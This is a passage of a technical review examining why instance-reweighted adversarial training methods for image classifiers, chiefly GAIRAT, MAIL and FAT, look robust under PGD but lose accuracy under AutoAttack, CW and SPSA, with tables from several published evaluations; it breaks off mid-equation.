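1. A network of the usual size can't fit all the attacked training images.
2. Fitting the guarded images uses capacity that the attackable ones need.
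3. Attackable images contribute most to robustness on new images.
4. Multiplying an image's loss by a weight moves capacity to that image.

If one of these is false, weighting may still help, but the reason must be something other than scarce capacity.

### Whether networks fail to fit the attacked images

The evidence for the first claim is that networks such as ResNet-18 hardly reached zero error on attacked training images in 100 epochs. But in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD at ε = 8/255. It reached almost 100% accuracy on the training images under the same attack, with both standard adversarial training and TRADES.

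They then gave every training image a random label, which makes about nine labels in ten wrong. TRADES still reached nearly 100%. Standard adversarial training didn't converge, and changing the architecture, the optimizer, the number of attack steps or the perturbation bound didn't help. It converged when they began with the loss on clean images and gradually replaced it with the loss on attacked ones. The network and the final objective were the same, so the failure came from optimization, not a shortage of parameters.

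GAIRAT's main results come from a WideResNet-32-10, which is as wide as this network and slightly deeper, so it can presumably fit the attacked training images too, at least under the attack used in training. A stronger attack might still cause it to misclassify some of them.

A shortage of capacity also doesn't easily explain robust overfitting, because the network keeps fitting the attacked training images better while its test results get worse. In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2022), accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 52.29% at the best checkpoint to 44.43% at the last with a ResNet-18, and from 55.57% to 47.37% with a WideResNet-34-10. The larger network was more accurate at both checkpoints but lost slightly more accuracy between them, so extra capacity didn't prevent the decline.

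Zhang, Zhu and colleagues replied that, as the number of guarded images grows, correctly classified copies eventually make up most of each batch and reinforce what the network has already learned, so it learns little from the few misclassified ones. With their weights, robust training error was higher than in standard adversarial training, but robust test error was lower.

This reply concerns how much each image contributes to an update, not how many images a network can fit. It also doesn't explain why test error rises as the number of guarded images grows. An image becomes guarded because the network has learned to classify it under attack, so growth in that number is the same thing as falling robust training error.

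### Whether guarded images take capacity from attackable ones

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by their average loss under attack over all epochs. The ranking barely changed with the architecture or the length of training. They then trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs on the 10,000 easiest images, the 10,000 hardest or 10,000 chosen at random, with equal numbers from each class.

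Robust test error didn't rise late in training on the easiest images, while training on the random images produced the usual overfitting. With the hardest images, robust test accuracy stayed near 10%, the level of random guessing. A different optimizer fitted these images better but didn't improve that accuracy. Dropping the 40,000 easier images is an extreme form of weighting, and here it left the model without robustness on new images.

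The team also estimated an upper bound on each network's Lipschitz constant. It was about 145,000 for the easiest images, 936,000 for the random ones and 5.7 million for the hardest. Such bounds are loose, but a 39-fold difference suggests that fitting the hard images requires a much steeper function. This agrees with the theory of robust memorization, in which two classes separated by a wide gap need very few parameters. The guarded images therefore seem to need less capacity than the hard ones.

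When Liu and colleagues trained on all 50,000 images, the loss on the easiest tenth fell first. Late in training, the losses on the harder groups fell fastest, while robust test error rose. Fitting the easy images first didn't stop the network from fitting the hard ones later.

A much smaller network might behave differently. One could test this by training it with and without the guarded images and comparing its error on the same attackable training images. GAIRAT's higher training error can't replace this test because it is measured over all the images together.

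### Milder perturbations

The year before GAIRAT, several of the same researchers proposed making the hardest examples easier. In *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that PGD continues after it has fooled the network. The adversarial copy of a cat can therefore end up deep among the dogs, and vice versa, which they called cross-over mixture. In an eight-layer network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, the seventh layer's outputs for the two classes overlapped severely when PGD ran for the full 20 steps, but much less when it stopped at the first wrong answer.

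Friendly adversarial training (FAT) uses this early stop, ending the attack τ steps after the network first misclassifies the copy. If that never happens, it trains on the final copy. Suppose the full attack lowers the true class's probability to 0.10, which gives a loss of 2.30. FAT might stop at 0.45, which gives a loss of 0.80. FAT therefore reduces the influence of a very vulnerable image, while GAIRAT increases it.

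As τ increased, clean accuracy kept falling, while robust accuracy levelled off around τ = 2. The table shows results on CIFAR-10. Zhang, Xu and colleagues took the baseline figures from other papers.

| Network and method | Clean | PGD-20 | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-32-10, standard adversarial training | 87.30% | 45.80% | 46.80% |
| WideResNet-32-10, FAT at ε = 8/255 | 89.34% | 46.13% | 46.82% |
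| WideResNet-32-10, FAT at ε = 16/255 | 87.00% | 49.86% | 48.65% |
| WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | 84.92% | 56.61% | 54.47% |
| WideResNet-34-10, FAT for TRADES at ε = 8/255 | 86.60% | 55.98% | 54.29% |
| WideResNet-34-10, FAT for TRADES at ε = 16/255 | 84.39% | 57.12% | 54.36% |

At the usual bound, FAT improved clean accuracy by about two points and barely changed robust accuracy, so the attack steps beyond the boundary seemed to add little. But in the later comparison with GAIRAT, FAT's best checkpoint did about five points worse than standard adversarial training under the stronger PGD+ attack. Some of FAT's apparent robustness therefore came from the weakness of the test attack.

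FAT's results don't establish which images deserve more weight, because FAT changes how far an image is perturbed, whereas GAIRAT changes how much the image's loss counts.

### The dispute over hard and easy images

Yu and colleagues attributed robust overfitting to images with a small loss. They first varied the perturbation bound and found no robust overfitting when it was small. Then they fixed the bound at 8/255 and removed images according to their current loss. Robust overfitting still occurred when they removed large-loss images at epoch 100, but not when they removed small-loss images from the start of training.

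This doesn't necessarily contradict what Liu and colleagues found, because the two teams measured loss differently. An image with a loss of 2.5 for the first 100 epochs and 0.3 for the next 100 has an average loss of 1.4, so Liu and colleagues would rank it as harder than an image whose loss is always 0.4. After epoch 100, Yu and colleagues would count it as a small-loss image. They found that the damage came mainly from images like this, whose loss became small only after the learning rate dropped. Many of these are probably the same images that Liu and colleagues saw the network fitting late in training.

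| Study | Measure of difficulty | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Zhu and colleagues | Attack steps during which the image stays correctly classified | Gave guarded images almost no weight | Less overfitting under PGD-20 |
| Liu and colleagues | Average loss over all epochs | Trained on 10,000 easy, random or hard images | No overfitting with the easy images, near-chance robust test accuracy with the hard ones |
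| Yu and colleagues | Current loss | Removed small-loss or large-loss images | Overfitting stopped only without the small-loss images |

If hard images cause the overfitting, removing the large-loss images at epoch 100 should have reduced it, but it did not. This may be because images of moderate difficulty remained in the training set, where the network could still fit them later.

The experiment by Yu and colleagues suggests another reason why GAIRAT overfits less under PGD-20. GAIRAT gives guarded images almost no weight, which is close to removing small-loss images. Once the network has learned an image, that image stops affecting the updates, much as if training had stopped early for it alone. This would reduce overfitting even in a network with plenty of capacity.

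To avoid losing training data, Yu and colleagues tried raising the small losses instead. Their loss-scaling method scales every loss below 1.5 up to 1.5. An image with a loss of 0.05 gets a weight of 30, so its gradient with respect to the true class's logit becomes 1.46, larger than the 0.90 for an image whose true class has a probability of 0.10. Their other method, weight perturbation, shifts the network's weights in the direction that raises the small losses before computing the update. The table gives the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

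| Method | PGD-20, best | PGD-20, last | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 52.29% | 44.43% | 47.99% | 42.08% |
| Loss scaling | 56.90% | 56.87% | 28.12% | 26.93% |
| Weight perturbation | 58.48% | 57.65% | 50.70% | 50.32% |

Loss scaling gives more weight to easy images and GAIRAT gives more to hard ones, yet both raised accuracy under PGD-20 by several points. A gain under PGD is therefore poor evidence that a method emphasises the right images. Under AutoAttack, loss scaling was about 20 points less accurate than equal weighting.

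Liu and colleagues tested the reverse of GAIRAT, giving hard images less weight, and measured accuracy under AutoAttack. They weighted each image by the probability the network gave its true class on the attacked copy. In a fast version of adversarial training with a WideResNet-34, this raised accuracy from 44.48% to 46.15%. When they fine-tuned an already robust network for five epochs with 500,000 additional images, it raised accuracy from 55.49% to 56.41%. On SVHN, the gain was 0.5 points after five epochs and almost nothing after one.

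Ge, Li and colleagues, in *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training*, varied the weights of the two parts of the TRADES loss separately. They picked the hardest 30% and the easiest 30% of training images using a running average of the true class's probability under attack. Raising the weight of the divergence term on the easy images improved robustness more, and reduced clean accuracy less, than raising it on the hard ones, but the increase was also larger on the easy images (from 6 to 18) than on the hard ones (from 6 to 8). Raising the weight of the clean cross-entropy on the hard images improved clean accuracy but made robust overfitting severe.

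These results count against giving the hardest images the most weight, but they don't show that images near the boundary are useless. The hardest images often lie far on the wrong side of the boundary, while many images near it may be in the middle 40% that Ge and colleagues left unchanged. Liu and colleagues also found that adding harder images to a training set of easy ones improved the best checkpoint, though not always the last one. Hard images are useful if training stops before the network fits them too closely.

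### A mislabelled image near the boundary

Many of the hardest images in CIFAR-10 and SVHN are ambiguous or mislabeled. Suppose a photograph of a cat is labeled "dog" and lies close to the boundary between the two classes. As long as the network correctly classifies it as a cat, GAIRAT gives the image the largest weight. FAT with τ = 0 stops before the first attack step and trains on the clean photograph, so the network doesn't have to learn to predict "dog" throughout the surrounding ball. Liu and colleagues give the image little weight.

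Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved that fitting wrong labels can destroy robustness. Suppose all images fall into 100 equally likely balls of radius ρ, each containing images of only one true class, and 1% of the training labels are wrong. With about 76,000 training images, there is a 95% chance that every ball contains at least one mislabelled image. A classifier that fits all the labels is wrong on these images. Every other image in a ball is within 2ρ of a mislabelled one, so an attacker who can move an image that far always succeeds. The classifier may still be right on almost every clean test image.

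CIFAR-10 doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions at the usual bound, because its differently labelled training images are too far apart for a mislabelled cat and a correctly labelled one to share a ball that small. Any harm from wrong labels must therefore come from how the network generalizes from them. In a related result for linear regression, *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) proved that the smallest-norm model that fits noisy data exactly is vulnerable to attack even when its ordinary test error is low.

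Sanyal and colleagues also inspected the training images that robust networks get wrong. Networks trained with standard adversarial training or TRADES did not fit some mislabelled images and some correctly labelled images that were unusual for their class. The training algorithm can't distinguish an unusual dog from a cat labelled "dog", because both have a high loss and a label that their neighbours don't share. Learning the unusual dog is useful because the test set contains similar dogs, but learning the mislabelled cat is harmful. A weight based on the number of attack steps, the loss or the margin raises or lowers the influence of both images together.

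A correct label can also set an overconfident target. Dong and colleagues argued that the attacked copy of an image near the decision boundary should get only a moderate probability for its true class, whereas cross-entropy keeps rewarding a probability closer to 1. They attributed robust overfitting to memorizing these overconfident targets. Giving such examples more weight pushes the network further towards those targets.

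### The blocking effect and support vectors

Cross-entropy has larger gradients on hard images, so those images can contribute most of a batch's gradient. Suppose a batch of 128 has 100 guarded images with a true-class probability of 0.95 under attack and 28 attackable images with a probability of 0.20. The gradient with respect to the true class's logit has magnitude 0.05 for each guarded image and 0.80 for each attackable one, so the totals are 5 and 22.4. The attackable images are 22% of the batch but account for 82% of this gradient.

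Zhang, Zhu and colleagues justified explicit weights by the blocking effect, which would weaken this preference by narrowing the differences between losses. For example, suppose two images have losses of 0.1 and 2.0 early in training, with gradients in a ratio of about 1 to 9. If training moves the losses to 0.4 and 0.9, the ratio shrinks to 1 to 1.8, even though one image may still be much closer to the boundary. Explicit weights would restore the difference between the gradients.

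Measured losses don't show such narrowing. Yu and colleagues found that training with a strong attack left many images with small losses and many with large ones, while training with a weak attack left mostly small losses. According to *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022), more than 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images had a loss below 0.5 late in standard adversarial training. The final probabilities used to compute the loss also seem to contain enough information to estimate distance from the boundary, since MAIL computes its weights from them and did about as well as GAIRAT under PGD on CIFAR-10.

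As a precedent for their method, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues pointed to the support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points. Its hinge loss is max(0, 1 − m), where m is a point's score, signed so that a positive value means the point is classified correctly. A point with a score above 1 has zero loss and zero gradient, so only the points with scores of 1 or less, called support vectors, determine the boundary.

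However, a support vector machine finds these points without anyone weighting them. The usual version also limits any single point's influence on the boundary, which protects it from wrong labels. Multiplying the hinge loss of a mislabelled point by 4 raises that limit fourfold. By contrast, statisticians developed robust estimators to reduce the influence of outliers. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues grouped GAIRAT with boosting algorithms such as AdaBoost, which concentrate on the examples that earlier classifiers got wrong.

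### Why weights lose their influence on separable data

If a network can classify every training point correctly, the importance weights have less and less effect as training continues. An example with two points shows why. A linear classifier without a bias computes the score $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. A positive score means "cat" and a negative score means "dog". The cat is at (3, 0) and the dog is at (0, −1), so the cat is easier to keep far from the boundary.

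Training starts at zero and uses gradient descent with small steps on the sum of the two weighted losses. Let t be the number of steps times the step size. For a point with weight ω at distance r from the origin, the margin m (the score, with its sign reversed for the dog) satisfies

$$m+e^{m}=1+\omega r^2t$$

For large t, the margin m is close to ln(ωr²t), which equals ln ω + ln r² + ln t. The weight ω therefore adds a fixed amount to the margin, which is 4.6 for a weight of 99. Since ln t grows without limit for both points, the ratio of their margins approaches 1 for any positive weights.

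The table gives each point's distance from the decision boundary, first with equal weights and then with weights of 1.98 for the dog and 0.02 for the cat.

| Training time t | Equal weights: dog | Equal weights: cat | Unequal weights: dog | Unequal weights: cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 1.69 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 1.21 | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.93 | 1.08 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
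| Limit | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Both runs end with the same boundary, the one a support vector machine would choose. Early on, the large weight moves the boundary away from the dog but leaves the cat, previously the safer point, only 0.25 from it. With a milder ratio of 9 to 1, both points would start 0.95 from the boundary. Well-chosen weights can speed up training, but they don't change the final boundary.

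In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018), Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved the general result that gradient descent on unweighted logistic regression approaches the maximum-margin boundary when the data are linearly separable, though very slowly. Liu and colleagues extended this to adversarial training with Euclidean perturbations that leave the data separable. In the example, an attack of size 0.5 brings both points 0.5 closer to the boundary, so the boundary equidistant from them stays in the same place.

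Deep networks behave similarly in experiments. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019), Byrd and Lipton found that example weights affected networks early in training but that the effect faded over later epochs. Penalizing large parameters restored some of the effect, as did batch normalization, which rescales a layer's values during training. Zhai, Dan and colleagues explained the fading theoretically in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022), where ERM means training with equal weights. They proved that very wide networks end up close to the equally weighted solution even if the example weights change during training, as long as those weights settle at positive values. Penalizing large parameters changed this result only if the penalty was strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.

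If the network can't fit the data, the weights change the final result. Suppose a small network can't distinguish six similar photographs of cats, five labelled "cat" and one labelled "dog". With equal weights, the loss is lowest when the network gives all six a probability of 5/6 for "cat". If the network resists the attack at that point, GAIRAT gives the five correct images a combined weight of 0.00025 and the mislabelled one a weight of almost 1, so the next updates push the network towards "dog". Once the attack begins to succeed on the five correct images, their weights rise and push the network back. It ends up less confident in the right answer than it would be with equal weights, because the weighting redirects its limited capacity to the mislabelled image.

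The weights also matter if training stops early, as it usually does in adversarial training because of robust overfitting. In the earlier batch of ten images, GAIRAT gave each guarded image a weight of 0.00018. For an image that kept this weight, 70 epochs of weighted training would count for about 1% of one epoch with equal weights. Reaching the common solution that the theory predicts would take far more training than is practical, so GAIRAT's weights can have a large effect on the network, which may help or harm it.

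## What stronger attacks found

Weighted training showed gains against PGD test attacks that maximize cross-entropy, the same loss that the training attack maximizes. From 2021, other researchers tested the weighted models with attacks that use a different loss or no gradients. Several methods that had beaten standard adversarial training did worse than it under these attacks.

### Multiplying the logits during the attack

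In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) made one change to PGD, multiplying all the logits by a constant α before the softmax. The attack then follows the gradient of the resulting cross-entropy. The multiplication affects only the search for an adversarial image, which the unmodified network then classifies.

Scaling the logits by α changes which wrong classes the attack pushes towards. Suppose an image has a logit of 0.5 for the true class, 0.3 for the closest wrong class and 0 for the other eight. Each wrong class contributes to the gradient in proportion to its probability. At α = 1, the ten probabilities are nearly equal, so the closest wrong class has only 14% of the wrong classes' total, and the attack mostly pushes towards the eight that are further from overtaking the true class. At α = 10, the logits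 become 5, 3 and 0, and the closest wrong class's share rises to 72%.

Hitaj and colleagues attributed the effect to stronger gradients. But PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so the change in direction probably matters more.

They trained a WideResNet-32-10 with the public GAIRAT code, using only the CIFAR-10 training images, and tried values of α from 0.01 to 100. GAIRAT's accuracy was lowest at α = 10. For standard adversarial training and friendly adversarial training (FAT), the strongest setting was α = 1, which is ordinary PGD. The table compares their measurements at α = 10 with the last-checkpoint figures from the GAIRAT paper.

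| Method | PGD-20, published | PGD-20, α = 10 | PGD+, published | PGD+, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% | 46.08% | 49.96% |
| FAT | 46.79% | 68.63% | 45.80% | 69.30% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% | 50.32% | 43.27% |

The first two rows mix different networks. Hitaj and colleagues downloaded public models for standard adversarial training and FAT, and these don't match the published figures beside them. The effect of α can be judged reliably only within one network, so FAT's apparent rise from 46.79% to 68.63% doesn't measure it. Hitaj and colleagues also describe GAIRAT's drop as one from 55% to 44%, so their retrained network seems to have started close to the published accuracy.

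More PGD steps would not have revealed the problem. An attack with 200 very small steps barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy, because it still used the same loss.

In the experiment, PGD overstated GAIRAT's robustness by about ten points. The result doesn't establish that GAIRAT is less robust than standard adversarial training, because the two networks had different training setups.

### Five methods under AutoAttack

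Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022) made a more controlled comparison in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*. Most training settings were the same for every method, although MMA, which adjusts the perturbation bound for each image, kept its own schedule. They trained a variant of ResNet-18 on three datasets and a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, using ten-step PGD at ε = 8/255. They trained each network three times and reported average accuracy under AutoAttack at the same bound.

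| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | SVHN, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 48.0% | 51.9% | 45.6% | 23.7% |
| MART | 46.9% | 50.4% | 46.9% | 23.9% |
| MAIL | 39.6% | 43.3% | 41.2% | 16.7% |
| GAIRAT | 37.7% | 41.8% | 37.6% | 19.8% |
| MMA | 37.2% | 43.1% | 41.0% | 18.4% |

With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, AutoAttack found adversarial examples for about 1,030 more of the 10,000 test images after GAIRAT than after standard adversarial training, a deficit of 10.3 points. GAIRAT, MAIL and MMA did worse than standard adversarial training in every column, by 3.9 to 10.8 points. The standard deviations over the three runs were about one point or less, so chance can't explain these gaps.

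MART came much closer. It gained 1.3 points on SVHN and lost 1.1 and 1.5 points on CIFAR-10. Its gain of 0.2 points on CIFAR-100 is within the variation between runs. MART also differs most from the other methods in how it uses weights, since it keeps the full cross-entropy for every image.

The weighted models lost robustness, and most were also less accurate on clean images. With the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training classified 81.6% of clean images correctly, compared with 79.5% for MAIL, 78.7% for GAIRAT and 78.3% for MART. Only MMA improved on clean images, reaching 85.5%.

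Kanai and colleagues selected the best checkpoint by its accuracy under PGD, which may have hurt the weighted methods, because a checkpoint that does unusually well under PGD isn't necessarily the best under AutoAttack. They used the same rule for standard adversarial training, but its results under the two attacks agree much better.

### The loss matters more than the number of steps

Kanai and colleagues also ran several attacks separately. The PGD and CW attacks in the next table both took 100 steps, but CW replaces cross-entropy with a difference of logits. SPSA estimates a direction without using the network's gradient, by making small random changes to the image and observing how the output changes. It used 256 such samples at each of 100 steps. The figures are for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

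| Method | PGD | CW | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 52.5% | 50.0% | 56.8% | 48.0% |
| MART | 54.0% | 48.7% | 54.2% | 46.9% |
| MAIL | 55.0% | 42.1% | 49.1% | 39.6% |
| GAIRAT | 62.0% | 40.0% | 47.4% | 37.7% |
| MMA | 51.6% | 51.0% | 56.3% | 37.2% |

GAIRAT had the highest accuracy under PGD and almost the lowest under AutoAttack, a drop of 24.3 points. Replacing PGD's cross-entropy loss with the CW loss accounts for 22.0 of those points. The same replacement lowered the accuracy of standard adversarial training by only 2.5 points.

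The SPSA results support the suspicion that GAIRAT masks gradients. SPSA estimates the gradient, so it should normally be weaker than PGD, which computes it. SPSA was weaker against standard adversarial training, but against GAIRAT it was stronger by 14.6 points. CW, which also computes gradients, was stronger than SPSA against every method in the table. The gradients of GAIRAT's logits are therefore useful to an attacker, and the masking comes from combining them through cross-entropy.

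MMA failed only under AutoAttack, which lowered its accuracy to 37.2%. CW and SPSA both left it above 50%, so someone who had checked MMA with just those two attacks would have concluded that it was about as robust as standard adversarial training.

Kanai and colleagues also compared AutoAttack's four components. Nearly all the methods that favour important images did better than standard adversarial training under APGD with cross-entropy, as they had under PGD. Their weaker results against the full AutoAttack must therefore come mainly from the other three: APGD with the targeted DLR loss, FAB and Square. MMA resisted Square but not the gradient-based attacks.

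Wang and colleagues, who proposed MAIL, measured GAIRAT's robust accuracy on a ResNet-18 at 50.95% under APGD with cross-entropy and 33.35% under the full AutoAttack. AutoAttack's other three components thus broke at least another 17.6% of the test images.

Fakorede and colleagues ran Square on its own against a WideResNet-34-10 trained with GAIRAT. Accuracy was 51.97%, compared with 42.29% under AutoAttack, so attacks that follow gradients with a loss other than cross-entropy must cause much of AutoAttack's drop in accuracy. An attack with a similar aim to FAB left GAIRAT at 44.50%.

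### Disagreements between the evaluations

All three papers report that GAIRAT is less robust than standard adversarial training, but their results for MAIL and MART conflict. The table gives the difference in AutoAttack accuracy between each weighted method and its unweighted baseline on CIFAR-10, in percentage points. The larger network is a WideResNet-32-10 in Wang and colleagues' experiments and a WideResNet-34-10 in the other two papers.

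| Comparison | Evaluation | ResNet-18 | WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIRAT and standard adversarial training | Kanai and colleagues | −10.3 | −10.1 |
| | Wang and colleagues | −11.6 | −8.2 |
| | Fakorede and colleagues | −15.0 | −9.6 |
| MAIL-AT and standard adversarial training | Kanai and colleagues | −8.4 | −8.6 |
| | Wang and colleagues | −0.7 | −1.4 |
| MART and standard adversarial training | Kanai and colleagues | −1.1 | −1.5 |
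| | Wang and colleagues | +3.5 | +2.9 |
| | Fakorede and colleagues | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| MAIL-TRADES and TRADES | Wang and colleagues | +2.5 | +0.5 |

Part of the disagreement comes from the baseline. With a ResNet-18, Wang and colleagues measured 44.90% for standard adversarial training, while the other two papers measured 47.92% and 48.0%. Against a baseline of 48%, Wang and colleagues' MAIL-AT network, at 44.22%, would be almost four points behind, and most of MART's gain would disappear.

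Kanai and colleagues also list a different midpoint for MAIL's weighting function, β = 0.5, while Wang and colleagues used −0.5. This may be only a difference in notation. If it is real, it changes the method considerably, because an attacked image exactly on the boundary would get a weight of 0.993 before normalization instead of 0.0067.

Kanai and colleagues set GAIRAT's λ to 3, which makes the weights much milder than the λ = −1 that Fakorede and colleagues give. An image that withstands all ten attack steps counts about 1/56 as much as one that the network misclassifies from the start, compared with about 1/163,000 as much at λ = −1. GAIRAT still lost ten points with the milder weights, so its failure doesn't depend on the most extreme ones, although the larger loss on the ResNet-18 with λ = −1 suggests that extreme weights may make it worse.

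Fakorede and colleagues also report results for MAIL-AT, but these add little independent evidence. Their AutoAttack figures for CIFAR-10, including the standard deviations, match those of Wang and colleagues to the second decimal place, even though the larger networks in the two papers have different depths. Fakorede and colleagues probably took the figures from the earlier paper.

Their results for GAIRAT on CIFAR-10 differ from earlier ones and appear to come from new runs. They also tested a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs. GAIRAT reached 12.92% under AutoAttack, compared with 18.06% for standard adversarial training and 19.23% for MART. Even under PGD-20, GAIRAT was almost seven points behind standard adversarial training, so its gain under PGD doesn't carry over to every dataset.

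Fakorede and colleagues checked AutoAttack's results with a second set of attacks, the Margin Decomposition Ensemble. On CIFAR-10, the two ensembles' results were within half a point of each other for every method, so the low scores are not specific to AutoAttack.

### Testing the capacity argument

These results also test the argument that weighting helps because networks are too small. If weighting makes better use of limited capacity, it should do relatively better on the ResNet-18, which has about a quarter as many parameters as the WideResNet-34-10.

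In the comparison by Kanai and colleagues, GAIRAT trailed standard adversarial training by 10.3 points on the small network and 10.1 on the large one, and MAIL trailed it by 8.4 and 8.6 points. These differences between the networks are smaller than the variation between runs, so the comparison shows no clear effect of network size. In the other two papers, GAIRAT trailed by more on the small network, the opposite of what the capacity argument predicts.

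MAIL-TRADES is the best counterevidence. It improved on TRADES by 2.5 points with a ResNet-18 and by 0.5 with a WideResNet-32-10. One would expect the gain to shrink with a larger network if weighting made up for missing capacity. But this compares only two network sizes, and the larger network has less room to improve because its baseline is already five points higher.

The test is also indirect, because weighting could save capacity and still do harm in some other way, and that harm might be greater in a small network. None of the three papers both tuned the weights separately for each network size and compared networks much smaller than a ResNet-18. The results rule out a large benefit from GAIRAT's weights at the usual sizes, but not a small benefit from milder weights on a network that is clearly too small.

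### Weighted TRADES

Wang and colleagues recommended MAIL-TRADES as the default version of their method because of its results under AutoAttack. They trained each network five times. The table compares MAIL-TRADES with TRADES and standard adversarial training on three datasets.

| Dataset and network | Standard adversarial training | TRADES | MAIL-TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 44.90% | 48.10% | 50.60% |
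| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32-10 | 48.46% | 53.40% | 53.90% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 46.58% | 45.74% | 49.10% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 24.76% | 24.90% | 24.80% |

The gains with the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN are much larger than the variation between runs. The gain with the WideResNet is barely larger than that variation, and there is no gain on CIFAR-100. Weighting can therefore improve robustness to AutoAttack in some settings.

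The weighting may also have traded some clean accuracy for robust accuracy. MAIL-TRADES lost 2.2 points of clean accuracy with the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 2.4 with the WideResNet and 4.0 on SVHN. Increasing the constant in front of the TRADES divergence term can have a similar effect without any weights. In Kanai and colleagues' experiments on SVHN, unweighted TRADES reached 49.4% under AutoAttack with a clean accuracy of 88.7%, close to the 49.10% and 89.68% of MAIL-TRADES. On CIFAR-10, however, their unweighted ResNet-18 reached only 48.8% with a clean accuracy of 82.5%, so the trade-off probably doesn't explain the whole gain there.

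The measure and the weighting function mattered much more under AutoAttack than under PGD. With the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, weighting TRADES by the step count κ gave 44.40% accuracy, 3.7 points lower than using no weights. Replacing the probabilistic margin with the logit margin in MAIL-TRADES lowered accuracy from 50.60% to 49.20%, although the two margins had performed almost equally under PGD.

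A step function with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 reached 50.30%. A hinge-shaped function, which gives some images no weight, reached 43.40%, and Wang and colleagues attributed the lower result to ignoring those images. MAIL-TRADES has the mildest weights of their main methods and keeps the clean cross-entropy for every image. Either feature may explain why it withstands AutoAttack better than MAIL-AT.

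Adding weights to MART lowered its score from 48.40% to 47.20% with weights based on the probabilistic margin, and to 46.00% with weights based on κ.

### GAIRAT with additional data

Hitaj and colleagues report that one GAIRAT model reached 59% accuracy under AutoAttack after training on CIFAR-10 and additional images labeled by another model. This is about 17 points higher than the best result in the three evaluations for GAIRAT trained on CIFAR-10 alone, so weighted training doesn't always produce a fragile network.

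The score doesn't show that the weights helped, because a network trained with extra data and equal weights can also reach 59%. Kanai and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 with standard adversarial training and a million synthetic images, and it reached 59.3% under AutoAttack. Those images were of a different kind from GAIRAT's extra data, so this isn't a direct comparison. Measuring what GAIRAT's weights contributed would require training a network of the same design on the same additional images without the weights. Hitaj and colleagues avoided the problem by retraining GAIRAT without the extra data.

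### The reply that no defence resists every attack

In *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues acknowledged that GAIRAT defends very well against PGD but less well against some other attacks. They argued that nobody can expect training with one specific attack to protect against every existing attack. For future work, they suggested building all known attacks into GAIRAT without making it too slow.

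AutoAttack stays inside the same ε-ball as PGD. Adversarial training aims to minimize the highest loss anywhere in that ball, and PGD is only a means of finding it. If AutoAttack finds an image in the ball that the network misclassifies, the network has failed at its original task, whichever algorithm found the image. Failure against an attack that rotated the image or used a larger perturbation bound would be excusable, because the network never trained to resist such changes.

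Standard adversarial training is also a counterexample to the reply. It trains on the same ten-step PGD attack as GAIRAT, but in the experiments of Kanai and colleagues its accuracy was only 4.5 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, while GAIRAT's was 24.3 points lower. Training with a single attack may explain the smaller drop, but it can't explain why GAIRAT's is five times as large.

Changing the training attack doesn't necessarily help either. When Wang and colleagues trained MAIL-AT on images from a CW attack instead of PGD, its accuracy under PGD rose from 55.25% to 65.55%, but its accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 44.22% to 37.20%. This experiment replaced one attack with another, so training on both together, as in locally reweighted adversarial training, might still work better.

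## Why weighted models break: small logit margins

On CIFAR-10, PGD usually found fewer adversarial examples in the weighted models than in models from standard adversarial training, while AutoAttack found more. Hitaj and colleagues attributed PGD's failure to find many of these examples to gradient masking that depends on the scale of the logits. Kim, Tack and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy Weighted Adversarial Training*, attributed the weighted models' vulnerability to outputs that are too uncertain, and Kanai and colleagues attributed it to logit margins that are too small.

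These explanations are compatible. When a network's logits are close together, its probabilities are nearly equal, its margins are small, and cross-entropy can send PGD in the wrong direction.

### How the scale of the logits misdirects PGD

Suppose an attacker multiplies every logit by α before computing the cross-entropy, and let $p_i$ be the resulting probabilities. The gradient with respect to the image is

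$$\nabla_x L_\alpha=\alpha\Big[(p_y-1)\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\nabla_x z_i\Big]$$

The probabilities of the wrong classes add up to $1-p_y$, so this equals

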